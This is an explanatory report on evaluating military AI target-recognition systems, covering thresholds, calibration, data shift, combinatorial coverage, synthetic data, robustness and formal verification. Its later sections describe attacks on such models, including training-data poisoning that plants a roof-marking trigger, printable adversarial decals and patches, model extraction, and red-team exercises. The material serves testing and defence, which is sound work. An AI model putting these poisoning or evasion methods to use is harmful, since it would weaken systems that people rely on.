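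Choosing a threshold usually doesn't require an exact figure for how much worse a missed launcher is than a false alarm. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one avoids 20 misses but adds 168 false alarms, or 8.4 per miss avoided. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one avoids seven more misses but adds 594 false alarms, or about 85 per miss avoided. The middle threshold is therefore the best of the three for anyone who thinks a miss is as bad as 9 to 84 false alarms. When the choice does depend on the exact figure, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss over the range of figures that experts find plausible.

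How bad each kind of error is depends on the use, so the same model may need different thresholds in different jobs. If analysts are searching an archive, a false alarm wastes a few seconds. If an alarm leads straight to a strike, a false one may kill the driver of a fuel truck. Someone who thinks such a false alarm is more than about 2.3 times as bad as missing a launcher should not use the system for strikes at any of the three thresholds, because even the high one gives 30 false alarms for 70 launchers found. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate the consequences of potential errors in the integrated system, which is the right place to do it because the model's scores contain no information about what happens after an alarm.

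### Confidence scores

Many systems show their scores to users as percentages. If these are real probabilities, they also determine where the threshold should be. When a vehicle has probability *q* of being a launcher, the expected loss is 10*q* if it is left unmarked and 1 − *q* if it is marked. Marking it has the lower expected loss whenever *q* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Flores and colleagues prove the general rule, but it works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the vehicles with a score of 70 per cent are launchers.

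To check calibration, testers sort the vehicles into groups by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that were launchers. If a group of 50 vehicles has an average score of 80 per cent but only 30 of them (60 per cent) are launchers, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points in that group. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of vehicles in each group.

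Accuracy cannot show whether a system is overconfident or too cautious. Baygin and colleagues constructed three sets of scores for the same 5,000 cases, one too cautious, one well calibrated and one overconfident. All three had an accuracy of 76.9 per cent and the same area under the ROC curve, but their calibration errors were 10.6, 1.3 and 9.4 percentage points, respectively.

The calibration error can also mislead when launchers are rare, because almost all its weight falls on vehicles that nobody would mistake for a launcher. The 50 vehicles above are 0.5 per cent of the 10,000, so their 20-point gap adds 0.1 points to the total. Testers should publish the gap for each group, especially the groups with high scores, which analysts will act on.

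Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every vehicle a score of 1 per cent would be perfectly calibrated on this test set but could not tell a launcher from a bus. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a launcher, 0 for anything else).

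Calibration also depends on the base rate. If launchers fall from one vehicle in 100 to one in 1,000 and otherwise look the same, a vehicle that was correctly scored at 50 per cent should now score about 9 per cent. An analyst who still sees "50 per cent" on the screen will greatly overestimate the chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

### Predicting numbers

Some models predict a quantity, such as a launcher's position, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. For these models, testers measure the size of the errors. Mean absolute error is the average size, while mean squared error squares each error before averaging, so large errors count for much more. Maximum error is the largest single error in the test.

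Baygin and colleagues compare two models on 100 predictions. One is off by 2 every time, while the other is off by 0.5 in 95 cases and by 30 in the remaining five.

| | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always off by 2 | 2.000 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Usually off by 0.5, sometimes by 30 | 1.975 | 45.2 | 30 |

The second model looks slightly better on mean absolute error and much worse on the other two. But mean squared error can also hide a rare, very large error. If a model is off by 2 metres in 9,999 predictions and by 100 metres in one, its mean squared error is 5.0, compared with 4.0 if every error were 2 metres. The guidebook warns that extreme errors are not unusual in machine learning, particularly for inputs far from the bulk of the training data. Developers can train a model to limit its largest error, though this usually makes the average error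 worse. Testers should also report the largest error they found, although larger ones may exist.

An average error can also hide how often a system would lead an official to the wrong decision. Britain's Home Office is testing software that estimates the ages of asylum seekers from photographs. POST, the British Parliament's science office, reports that the mean absolute error of such software on visa photographs has fallen from 4.3 to 3.1 years. But the official needs to know whether someone is under 18. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the results for the Home Office's chosen supplier in *cognitec_001* (2026), a report card from NIST, the American standards agency. In webcam pictures from border crossings, the software put more than two thirds of 16-year-olds at 18 or over. In better photographs from immigration offices, it did so for more than a third. The Home Office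 can set a higher threshold, such as an estimated age of 20, which would protect more children but also treat more adults as children. It says that the software will not overrule officers' judgement.

### An evaluation with more than one figure

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a model called REACH VET every month to estimate each patient's risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. The model uses 61 variables, and the department flags the 0.1 per cent of patients with the highest scores. Clinicians then review the flagged patients' treatment and contact them. The threshold is in effect a quota, because the department sets it by rank instead of weighing the harm of missing a patient against the harm of a false alarm.

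The developers of the REACH VET suicide prediction model judged it mainly by how concentrated the risk was. They found that the suicide rate in the group it ranked at highest risk was 30 times the rate among patients overall. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) examined how many suicides the model predicted. They reconstructed all patients' scores at the start of each of five months in 2018, covering an average of 6,277,109 people, and checked for suicides and attempts over the next 30 days. The model flagged an average of 6,276 people a month.

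| Monthly average | Deaths by suicide | Deaths or attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Flagged patients | 3.4 | 324.8 |
| Precision | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Share missed | 98.1% | 85.5% |
| Rate among flagged patients, compared with the rest | 19.3 times | 169.7 times |

Harris and colleagues did not report accuracy, but for deaths it works out at 99.90 per cent. A model that flagged nobody would reach 99.997 per cent.

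The quota partly explains the low precision. With about 180 deaths a month and some 6,300 places on the list, even a perfect model would have a precision of only 2.8 per cent. The quota does not explain the missed deaths, because the list had room for all of those patients. The estimates are also uncertain because few flagged patients died, and the 95 per cent interval for precision runs from 0.034 to 0.087 per cent.

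Testing a model that is already in use is also difficult because if a clinician contacts a flagged patient and prevents a suicide, the records show a false positive. Harris and colleagues think this had little effect on their results, because an earlier evaluation found that the programme reduced recorded suicide attempts by 5 per cent and had no effect on deaths. That evaluation also linked the programme to more completed appointments and more safety plans, so the programme may be useful even if the model is weak. A precision of 0.054 per cent may be acceptable if an extra call from a clinician costs little and does no harm. But 98 per cent of the patients who died were not on the list, so those calls could not have reached them.

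## Does the test data match the place of use?

In late 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well when it had to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile seen by a sensor from an oblique angle. When it was given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said.

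The 90 per cent in the headline was the confidence score the program gave its answers, and nobody had confirmed it by testing. Simpson found this more worrying than the low accuracy. An analyst who relied on the scores would have had no warning that most of the answers were wrong.

Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result cannot show which change caused the poor performance. Three factors with two settings each give eight combinations, and the published account covers two of them.

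### What a test score describes

A test score estimates how well a model does on pictures from the same source as the test pictures. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat it as a guarantee about average performance on future data of that kind. The score holds in the field only if the labels are right, the test pictures are new to the model, the field has the same mix of conditions as the test set, and launchers and other vehicles each look the same in the field as in the test pictures.

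A change in the mix alone can make a large difference. Suppose the launcher finder's recall depends on the weather as follows.

| Weather | Recall | Share of launchers in the test set | Share of launchers in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 60% | 30% |
| Cloud | 85% | 30% | 30% |
| Snow | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall recall | | 88.5% | 78.0% |

Recall is 10.5 points lower in the field, although it is no lower in any one kind of weather. Testers who know the recall for each condition can calculate overall recall for any mix of conditions they expect, much as they can recalculate precision for a new base rate. They cannot account for sandstorms this way if the test set contains none.

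### Labels, provenance and leakage

The Department of Defense guidebook explains three checks that department policy requires on the data behind a model. Verification checks that the data are fit for training and testing a model, with correct labels, enough examples and no deliberate poisoning. Validation checks that the data suit the mission. Accreditation is an official's approval of the data for a particular use, so an official may accept a set of desert photographs for a desert mission but reject it for an Arctic one. As of February 2025, the department had not issued guidance on how to comply.

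Wrong labels can make a system look worse or better than it is. If 50 of the 1,000 "launchers" in a test set are fuel trucks, a flawless system will mark only the 950 real launchers and score 95 per cent. If the same people mislabelled the training set in the same way, the model may learn to mark fuel trucks as launchers, and the test will count those false alarms as successes. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, point out that buyers often want a machine-learning system because no other system can label the data correctly. Testers can at least ask two analysts to label a sample separately. If the analysts disagree about 5 per cent of the vehicles, a two-point difference between rival systems is weak evidence that one is better.

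Testers also need to know where the pictures came from and why someone took them. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Test photographs from the same clinics would have the same marks, so the model could score well on them but do worse on unmarked skin. The guidebook recommends a data card for each dataset, which records its source, purpose and date, any alterations, and known limitations. In the skin case, a card stating that doctors had already examined the patients might have prompted someone to look for traces of their judgement.

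Leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training. Suppose the air force's 20,000 photographs come from 200 flights, with 100 frames from each. If developers choose 4,000 frames at random for testing, almost every one will closely match a training frame taken a second earlier over the same launcher. The Department of Defense manual's ban on sharing photographs between the training and test sets does not prevent this, because the matching frames are different photographs. Developers can avoid the problem by reserving all 4,000 frames from 40 flights for testing.

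Data preparation can cause leakage too. The guidebook lists augmentation, which includes making altered copies of pictures, before the step that divides the data. A team that works in this order could train the model on a photograph and test it on the mirror image. Good test results don't rule out leakage, because a model that does as well in testing as in training may have learned to recognise launchers or may have been trained on the test photographs or copies of them. The safest test photographs are those the air force took after training ended.

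### Who should hold the independent test set?

The Department of Defense manual requires the organisations that run operational and live-fire tests to withhold and reserve the independent test data. They choose the data with a "trusted agent", whom they and the programme manager jointly appoint to help build and maintain the test sets. Someone from the programme manager's office would be a poor choice, because the manager is responsible for delivering the system.

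Even a secret test set becomes less useful each time testers use it. If a vendor submits 20 versions of the launcher finder and learns the score of each, it can offer the best one, and part of that version's lead will be luck. Detailed failure reports reveal more about the test pictures. The manual calls for the independent set to grow and become more comprehensive over time, which helps if testers also stop relying on pictures the vendor has learned about.

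### Distance from the training data and from the field

The manual requires testers to define what makes a test adequate. It gives two measures as examples. One is the similarity between the test data and the training data. The other is whether combinations of features in the dataset match those in the operational environment. The Department of Defense set no threshold for either.

The first measure is hard to use alone because a test set can be too similar to the training set or too different from it. A very similar set mostly tests how well the model handles familiar pictures. A set of holiday photos would be very different from the training data, but it would not test how well the model handles pictures of launchers. Testers therefore also need to compare their data with conditions in the field.

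One common way to compare two mixes of conditions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each condition, testers multiply its share in the field by the logarithm of (share in the field / share in the test set), then add up the results. For the weather example:

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.35

The divergence would be zero if the test set and the field had the same mix of weather. It is infinite if the field has a kind of weather missing from the test set. But it doesn't measure how hard each condition is for the model, so a shift towards clear weather would also raise the divergence, even though recall would improve.

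Testers must also know the conditions in the field, which may be the hardest part. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a check on data for aircraft under European guidelines. Two variables failed, partly because the check assumed that values would follow a broad bell curve. In realistic encounters, they cluster near small differences in altitude. The paper recommends using real surveillance records instead of assumed distributions.

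Even a perfectly representative test set contains few rare cases. If half a per cent of launchers are under camouflage netting, a test set with 1,000 launchers will include about five of them. A system that missed all five would lose only half a percentage point of recall. Testers should therefore keep a second set with many rare cases and report its results separately.

Developers have to be careful when they add rare cases to the training set, because too many pictures of an unusual object can lead a model to detect it where it isn't. The guidebook calls this fault "giraffing", after models that report giraffes in pictures without any.

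### Counting combinations of conditions

A test set can include every condition and still lack important combinations. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and asked image classifiers to name the objects. Each kind of object and background appeared equally often in every test, and only the pairing changed. Fourteen classifiers averaged 50.3 per cent accuracy with random pairings and 43.7 per cent with a pairing that Li chose because 20 other classifiers had scored lowest on it. Most of the drop came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, so the effect might be smaller for combinations that occur in real life.

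Combinatorial coverage measures how many of the possible combinations of conditions a dataset contains. Suppose testers describe each launcher photograph by terrain (desert, forest, mountain or city), weather (clear, cloud or snow), time (day, dusk or night) and viewing angle (overhead, oblique or low). There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 full combinations, but testers often count pairs instead, such as "snow at night". This practice comes from ordinary software testing, where interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures.

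Now suppose the air force's photographs have three gaps:

- Snow appears only in mountains, by day and from overhead.
- Night appears only in deserts, in clear weather and from overhead.
- Low angles appear only in cities, in clear weather and by day.

If the photographs include every combination of the remaining conditions, the count is as follows.

| Factors | Possible pairs | Pairs in the photographs |
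|---|---|---|
| Terrain and weather | 12 | 9 |
| Terrain and time | 12 | 9 |
| Terrain and angle | 12 | 9 |
| Weather and time | 9 | 6 |
| Weather and angle | 9 | 6 |
| Time and angle | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 63 | 45 |

Each condition appears at least once, so a simple checklist of individual conditions would show no gaps. However, the photographs cover only 45 of the 63 possible pairs of conditions (71 per cent) and 35 of the 108 full combinations (32 per cent). The list of missing pairs, such as cities at night, is more useful than these percentages because the air force can use it to decide what to photograph next.

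The percentage also depends heavily on which factors testers choose. Suppose they add the day of the week as a factor and already have photographs of every condition on all seven days. That adds 91 pairs, all of them covered, so coverage rises to 136 / 154, or 88 per cent, without any new photographs.

Pair coverage also does not show how many examples there are. Twelve well-chosen photographs could contain all 63 pairs. A test of ordinary software may need to include a faulty combination only once to reveal the fault. But models learn from repetition, so Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that one example of a combination in the training data may not be enough to influence them. In their pilot study, uneven numbers of examples sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and more data did not necessarily solve the problem.

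### What pair coverage predicts

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) describes models trained to detect aircraft in images of California. A model trained on southern images did worse in the north, but a model trained on northern images did not do worse in the south. The northern set contained 98 per cent of the southern set's pairs of conditions, while the southern set contained 88 per cent of the northern set's.

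The number of images does not explain the difference. *Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, 2020) reports about 22,000 images in the southern set and about 10,000 in the northern one. Still, this is a single comparison, and a random guess would have had an even chance of picking the better direction.

In a larger experiment, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how dense the writing was, and its position on a map of image features that a second network had learned. They then compared images whose pairs of factor values all occurred in the training data with images that had at least one new pair.

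| Rotation | Accuracy, all pairs in the training data | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

Images with new pairs were harder at every angle. This counts against earlier critics who argued that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural images. But coverage did not predict the level of accuracy. The network scored 99 per cent on upright digits and 21 per cent on digits turned by 90 degrees, even when all their pairs were familiar. In early trials without the map, which was the only factor designed to respond to rotation, coverage and error were not correlated.

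Testers can find out by experiment which factors matter. Lanus and Freeman describe a study of aircraft in satellite images. Researchers left one combination of conditions out of the training data, trained a model from scratch, and compared its results on test images with and without that combination. Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision and recall, while season affected only recall. The maximum angle from the vertical affected neither, although a change of angle was one of the three changes in the air force's missile test. A list of factors that works for one system may therefore be wrong for another.

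The evidence from language tasks is less favourable. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) tests models on SCAN, where they turn simple commands into sequences of actions. Whether a model got a command right was only weakly associated with how often concepts had appeared together in training.

Pair coverage is probably most useful for deciding which data to collect. In one study that Lanus and Freeman cite, retraining a model with a few images from the gaps in its data produced higher accuracy than retraining with the same number of random images. Setting a pass mark of, say, 95 per cent coverage would be a mistake without showing that the chosen factors affect the model.

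### Synthetic data

Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, according to Defense One. The air force may be unable, for example, to photograph a foreign launcher in snow. When developers lack the pictures they need, they can make synthetic data by altering real photographs, blending several, or producing images with a simulation.

Synthetic pictures are good for finding possible failures. If the launcher finder misses simulated launchers whenever snow covers the cab, engineers know what to investigate, and a few real photographs may be enough to confirm the problem. Success on synthetic pictures is weaker evidence that the model works, because it may be responding to something that exists only in the simulation, such as unusually sharp edges. The guidebook warns that developers and operators usually don't know in advance which patterns a model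 will rely on.

The guidebook suggests checking how well synthetic data match real data with principal components analysis, which finds the main ways a set of data varies. If the results for synthetic and real pictures are very different, the method of making the synthetic pictures is probably flawed. Testers can also compare which features most influence the model on each kind of picture. A more direct check is to simulate a condition for which real photographs exist. If recall is 97 per cent on simulated desert pictures and 90 per cent on real ones, the simulation is too easy. Equal scores would suggest that the simulated desert is realistic, but would not prove that the simulated snow is.

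Li similarly checked the pasted pictures by putting each object back onto its own background. For six of the 20 classifiers in the final test, this changed the number of correct answers by more than eight out of 800, although the scene was the same. Li excluded those six because their results would have mixed the effect of the new background with that of the editing.

Testers should report real and synthetic results separately. Suppose the launcher finder detects 420 of 500 launchers in real photographs (84 per cent) and 490 of 500 in simulated ones (98 per cent). The combined score is 91 per cent, so the system would pass a 90 per cent requirement that it fails on real photographs alone. The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to define clearly which data are real and which synthetic, but readers of the results also need both scores.

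### Models with equal scores

Two models can have the same test score but behave differently on new pictures. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 models for each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and network design. The models for each combination differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. A statistical test on accuracy could not distinguish 998 of the 1,000 models from the best model for the same combination.

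The models' results still differed for individual patients. One group of 50 models that classified blood cells gave conflicting results for 1.2 per cent of images. A group that classified breast ultrasounds did so for 50 per cent. For those patients, the diagnosis would depend on which random numbers the developers used. The researchers suggest running several models and sending cases to a human expert when the results differ too much.

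That study compared models on ordinary test data. D'Amour and colleagues also used stress tests, which change the data in ways that matter in practice, on models for images, language and health records. Models that scored equally well on ordinary data did not all get worse by the same amount under stress, even when they differed only in their random starting point. Neither study followed models into service, but the stress tests show what could happen there.

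Even if the launcher finder scores well in the desert, its performance in snow may depend largely on chance. Testers could ask the vendor to train five versions, then try each on a modest number of snow photographs. If recall ranged from 40 to 80 per cent, the air force would need to test the exact version it meant to use, and could not accept a retrained version merely because its desert score was unchanged.

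### Drift and new tests

A good match between test data and the field may not last. This drift can occur because the military uses the system for a new mission, an enemy responds to it, or the world changes. Engineers usually detect drift by comparing recent inputs with the data used to train and test the model. The guidebook notes that this may require recording inputs and outputs that no single mission needs, so buyers should ask for the recording equipment before the system is built.

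Pair coverage can help here too. If this month's photographs contain 50 pairs of conditions and eight of them never appeared in the test set, 16 per cent of the pairs are new. The air force can calculate this without knowing whether the model's answers were right, so it is an easy way to get an early warning.

Monitoring terrain, weather and viewing angles would not catch every kind of drift. If an enemy starts disguising launchers as fuel trucks, those conditions may stay the same while recall drops sharply. To notice this, analysts have to check the system's answers. They can estimate precision by checking a sample of the vehicles it marks. Estimating recall takes far more work, because they also have to search the unmarked vehicles for launchers. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, they would need to check about 10,000 vehicles to find 100 launchers.

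The Department of Defense manual requires programme managers to set criteria for new operational tests after fielding, and it mentions new sensors, new data and changing threats as reasons to evaluate a system again. For the launcher finder, the criteria might be:

- The air force changes the camera, the aircraft or the onboard computer.
- The vendor retrains or converts the model.
- Commanders want to use the system in a region or season missing from the test set.
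- More than 5 per cent of a month's photographs contain a new pair of conditions.
- Precision or recall in a regular sample falls below the original pass mark.

The first criterion would have required a new test of the air force's missile program as soon as the sensor changed. The last two criteria need enough data that an unusual week doesn't trigger a false alarm.

Commanders also need to decide what to do during the new test. The manual calls for ways to shut a system down or return to an earlier version when problems appear. Returning to an earlier version helps if a faulty update caused the problem. But if the enemy has started hiding its launchers under tarpaulins, the earlier version will probably miss them too, and analysts will have to search the photographs themselves.

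## How does the system behave under changed conditions and attack?

The launcher finder can miss a launcher because of fog, a scratched lens or a tarpaulin the enemy has used to cover it. Testers use the word "robustness" for performance under all these conditions, but a system that finds launchers in fog may miss one under a tarpaulin. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook notes that some technical communities use the word to mean insensitivity to small changes in input, while others use it to mean acceptable worst-case performance. Testers cannot check a requirement that a system be "robust" until someone specifies what will change and by how much.

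### Natural change, unfamiliar objects and attack

Natural changes make familiar objects harder to recognise. Bad weather dims the scene, sensors wear out, and a slow radio link forces heavier compression of the pictures. The correct labels stay the same, so testers can compare recall on clean and degraded pictures.

Unfamiliar inputs contain something that was absent from the training data, such as a new kind of farm machine. The model may have no correct label for it, so the most useful response is to flag the picture for an analyst. Suppose the system flags 150 of 200 pictures of unfamiliar vehicles, but also 50 of 1,000 pictures of familiar ones. It then catches 75 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures with a false-flag rate of 5 per cent, and neither rate can be worked out from its recall on launchers.

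In an attack, an opponent picks a change because it makes the system fail. The result depends on what the opponent knows about the model, what they can alter and how long they have to experiment, so a score means little unless testers report these conditions too. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, distinguishes attack from natural change in *SABER*, which describes its programme for testing battlefield AI against attack. Much research has dealt with natural change, but the military still has only a limited ability to check deployed systems for weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

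### Average and worst-case accuracy

Suppose testers alter each of 100 launcher photographs in ten ways, for example by adding ten different shadow patterns, and the system is right on 950 of the 1,000 altered images. How serious the 50 errors are depends on which photographs and alterations produced them.

Let *c*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if the system is right about photograph *i* after change *j*, and 0 if it is wrong. With *n* photographs and *m* changes, testers can calculate:

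- Average accuracy = (1/*nm*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *c*(*i*, *j*)
- Accuracy under the worst change for each photograph = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*j*</sub> *c*(*i*, *j*). A photograph counts as right only if the system is right under all ten changes.
- Accuracy under the worst single change = min<sub>*j*</sub> (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *c*(*i*, *j*). The same change applies to every photograph.

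| Where the 50 errors fall | Average | Worst change for each photograph | Worst single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five photographs fail under all ten changes | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Fifty photographs fail under one change each, five per change | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Fifty photographs fail under the same change | 95% | 50% | 50% |

Average performance is a fair measure for natural changes such as fog, which occur regardless of which photographs they will spoil, if testers weight each condition by how often it occurs. An opponent who paints a pattern on all their launchers has to choose it before the aircraft arrives, so performance under the single change that does the most harm across all photographs is a better measure. The worst change for each photograph matters most if an opponent can alter pictures after the camera has taken them, perhaps by breaking into the radio link.

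An attack can succeed much more often when it is tailored to each picture. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed printable roof decals to stop a model from outlining vehicles in simulated aerial pictures. One decal designed for all vehicles succeeded in 10 of 24 pictures. When they designed a separate decal for each picture, all 24 succeeded.

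Testing additional changes can lower the worst-case scores but never raise them. A vendor can therefore get a good worst-case score by trying very few changes, so a requirement needs to specify which changes the test must include.

### Failures between the test points

Suppose testers try the launcher finder at four altitudes and estimate its recall in between, as they would for an aircraft:

| Altitude | 1,000 m | 2,000 m | 3,000 m | 4,000 m |
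|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% |

A straight line through these points gives an estimated recall of 91 per cent at 2,500 metres. But suppose that between 2,400 and 2,600 metres, the software that shrinks the pictures blurs the gap between a launcher's cab and its tube, reducing recall to 35 per cent. None of the four tests would reveal this. Conventional methods judge an estimate's likely error from the scatter of the measured points. These points lie exactly on a line, so the estimate would look very reliable.

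Average recall over the whole range would be 87 per cent instead of 91, so even a precise measurement of the average would give little warning to a crew who always fly at 2,500 metres. The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that such failures can occur intermittently throughout the range of conditions, not only at its edges.

Adding test points at random is a slow way to find failures that occur only under narrow conditions. A random altitude has a one in 15 chance of falling in the band where the system fails, so testers would need 44 random points to have a 95 per cent chance of testing that band at least once. If the failure also required a sun angle and a viewing angle within equally narrow ranges, they would need about 10,100.

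### Looking for failures

To test how a system handles natural changes such as fog, testers can add artificial fog to the same photographs in steps and find the level at which recall drops below the pass mark. This shows much more than a single score for fog. One system's recall might fall from 94 per cent in clear air to 20 per cent in the thickest fog, while another's falls from 90 to 78. The results depend on how realistic the artificial fog is, and the tests cover only the conditions that testers think to include.

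Software can suggest combinations of test conditions that testers would overlook. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes automatic domain randomization, in which a program varies lighting, weather, terrain and sensor noise together. Experts still have to set realistic ranges, or the system may fail tests because of weather it would never encounter in use.

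The Department of Defense manual also mentions differential testing, which means running similar versions of a system on the same inputs and investigating where they disagree. This is useful when a vendor has compressed a model to fit on an aircraft's computer. If the original and compressed versions disagree about 300 of 10,000 unlabelled photographs, analysts need to check only those 300, though this method will miss mistakes that both versions make.

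Search-based testing uses each result to choose the next input. Testers might start with a simulated picture in which the system gives a launcher a score of 80 per cent, above the threshold of 50. They try moving the sun, raising the aircraft and adding haze, one at a time. If haze lowers the score most, to 71 per cent, they keep it and try further changes to the hazy picture. After 20 or 30 rounds, they may have a picture in which an analyst would spot the launcher but the system does not. They can then try to reproduce the failure with a real aircraft.

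This kind of search works best when the score falls gradually before the answer changes. If recall collapses abruptly at 2,600 metres, a search that starts at 3,500 metres may find nothing to guide it towards the failure. The tools described in the AI guidebook also need a simulation that an official has approved for testing, because a search in a poor simulation will mostly find faults in the simulation.

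Failing to find a successful attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the search method may be at fault. Shrestha and colleagues attacked one image model with decals that worked in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent for a plain decal. The program that designed the decals had been getting worse at its task as it ran, but the low success rate could have been mistaken for evidence that the model's design made it immune. After the researchers corrected the method, the success rate rose to 5.9 per cent.

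Testers can also hire expert attackers, known as a red team, to play the enemy. People can combine a decoy, a net and radio interference in ways that an automated search would not try. According to DARPA's programme manager for SABER, researchers have not fully explored such combinations. A red team's results depend on its skill, time and access. If a team fails after two days without seeing the model, an intelligence service with a stolen copy might still succeed.

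All these methods require testers only to run the system, so they work on models of any size. They can prove that a failure exists but not that there are no others.

### What a mathematical proof can show

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a precise specification for every input the specification covers. For one photograph, the specification might be that changing the brightness of any or all of the pixels by up to 1 per cent will never cause the system to miss the launcher. Testing could not establish this, because there are too many possible changes to try them all. But the proof applies only to that photograph. It does not cover other changes, such as fog, or show whether 1 per cent was a sensible limit.

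Size is the main obstacle to proving how a neural network will behave. Many networks are built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off. A network with 300 such units has up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, on-off patterns. Verification software can rule out many patterns at once, which makes exact proofs feasible for small networks, such as a controller that takes five or six numbers as input. Exact proofs are usually out of reach for an image model with hundreds of millions of parameters. The Department of Defense sets no size limit in its autonomous systems guidebook, but warns that very large systems can require a great deal of computation and that the method may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

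For larger models, the software can calculate bounds on the output instead, but these may be wider than the true range. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units both calculate 2*x*, and the final score is the first unit's output minus the second's, plus 0.1. The score is then always 0.1. A simple bounding method treats the units as independent, so it allows each output to be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 and calculates a score between −0.3 and 0.5. If the system marks a launcher whenever the score is above zero, it will mark one for every input in this range, but the method cannot prove this because its lower bound is below zero.

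Search and proof together give a range for a system's accuracy under the worst allowed change to each photograph. Suppose that, for the same set of changes, a search finds one that causes an error for each of 30 photographs out of 100, and verification proves that the system is right about another 45 under every change. The other 25 are unsettled, so the accuracy is between 45 and 70 per cent. Testers who report only the search would put it at 70 per cent.

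### Poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction

The Department of Defense manual requires attacks on AI to be part of live-fire testing, which examines whether a system can survive an enemy's attack and whether a weapon destroys its target. It names four kinds of attack but gives no metrics. Testers could use these:

| Attack | What the opponent does | What testers can measure |
|---|---|---|
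| Poisoning | Tampers with data used for training, validation or testing | Share of planted errors that the developer's checks find; recall after training on tampered data |
| Evasion | Alters the scene or the picture to cause a wrong answer | Recall with the alteration, without it, and with a plain object of the same size |
| Interrogation | Sends queries to learn how the system behaves | What a fixed number of queries reveals; whether operators notice them |
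| Extraction | Copies the model or recovers its training data | How often the copy agrees with the original; how many training photographs testers can recover |

The manual's definitions of interrogation and extraction are too broad to test against. It defines interrogation as querying an AI system to obtain information, which includes ordinary use. It defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which also describes the launcher finder's intended use. The table instead follows common usage in security research. Extraction in this sense matters partly because it gives an opponent a copy of the model on which to practise evasion in private. The manual's list also leaves out instructions hidden in text that a language model retrieves, which is unsurprising because the manual excludes generative AI.

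An ordinary accuracy test can miss poisoning. Suppose an opponent tampers with 100 of the 16,000 training photographs, and the model learns not to detect launchers with a certain roof marking. If no launcher in the test set has the marking, measured recall may still be 90 per cent, even though recall on marked launchers would be 10 per cent. An independent test set will not help unless it includes launchers with the marking.

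A better approach is to test the developer's defences, for example by planting 50 labelling errors in a copy of the training data and counting how many the developer's checks find. If the checks find 40, the detection rate is 80 per cent for errors of that kind. Testers should treat this rate as optimistic, because a real opponent would try to make the errors harder to find.

The manual took effect in December 2024, before the department had good tools for such tests. DARPA's programme manager says that no well-developed capability exists to assess deployed battlefield AI for vulnerabilities. SABER is meant to fill this gap with a red team for ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA gave BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract to develop methods and tools for the programme, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial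 intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), which appeared 14 months after the manual took effect.

### Printed patterns in physical tests

The evidence on evasion is more concrete than the evidence on poisoning because researchers can print a pattern and photograph it. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a detector that finds cars in aerial pictures, assuming that the attacker knew everything about the model. They compared a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof with long strips on the ground around it.

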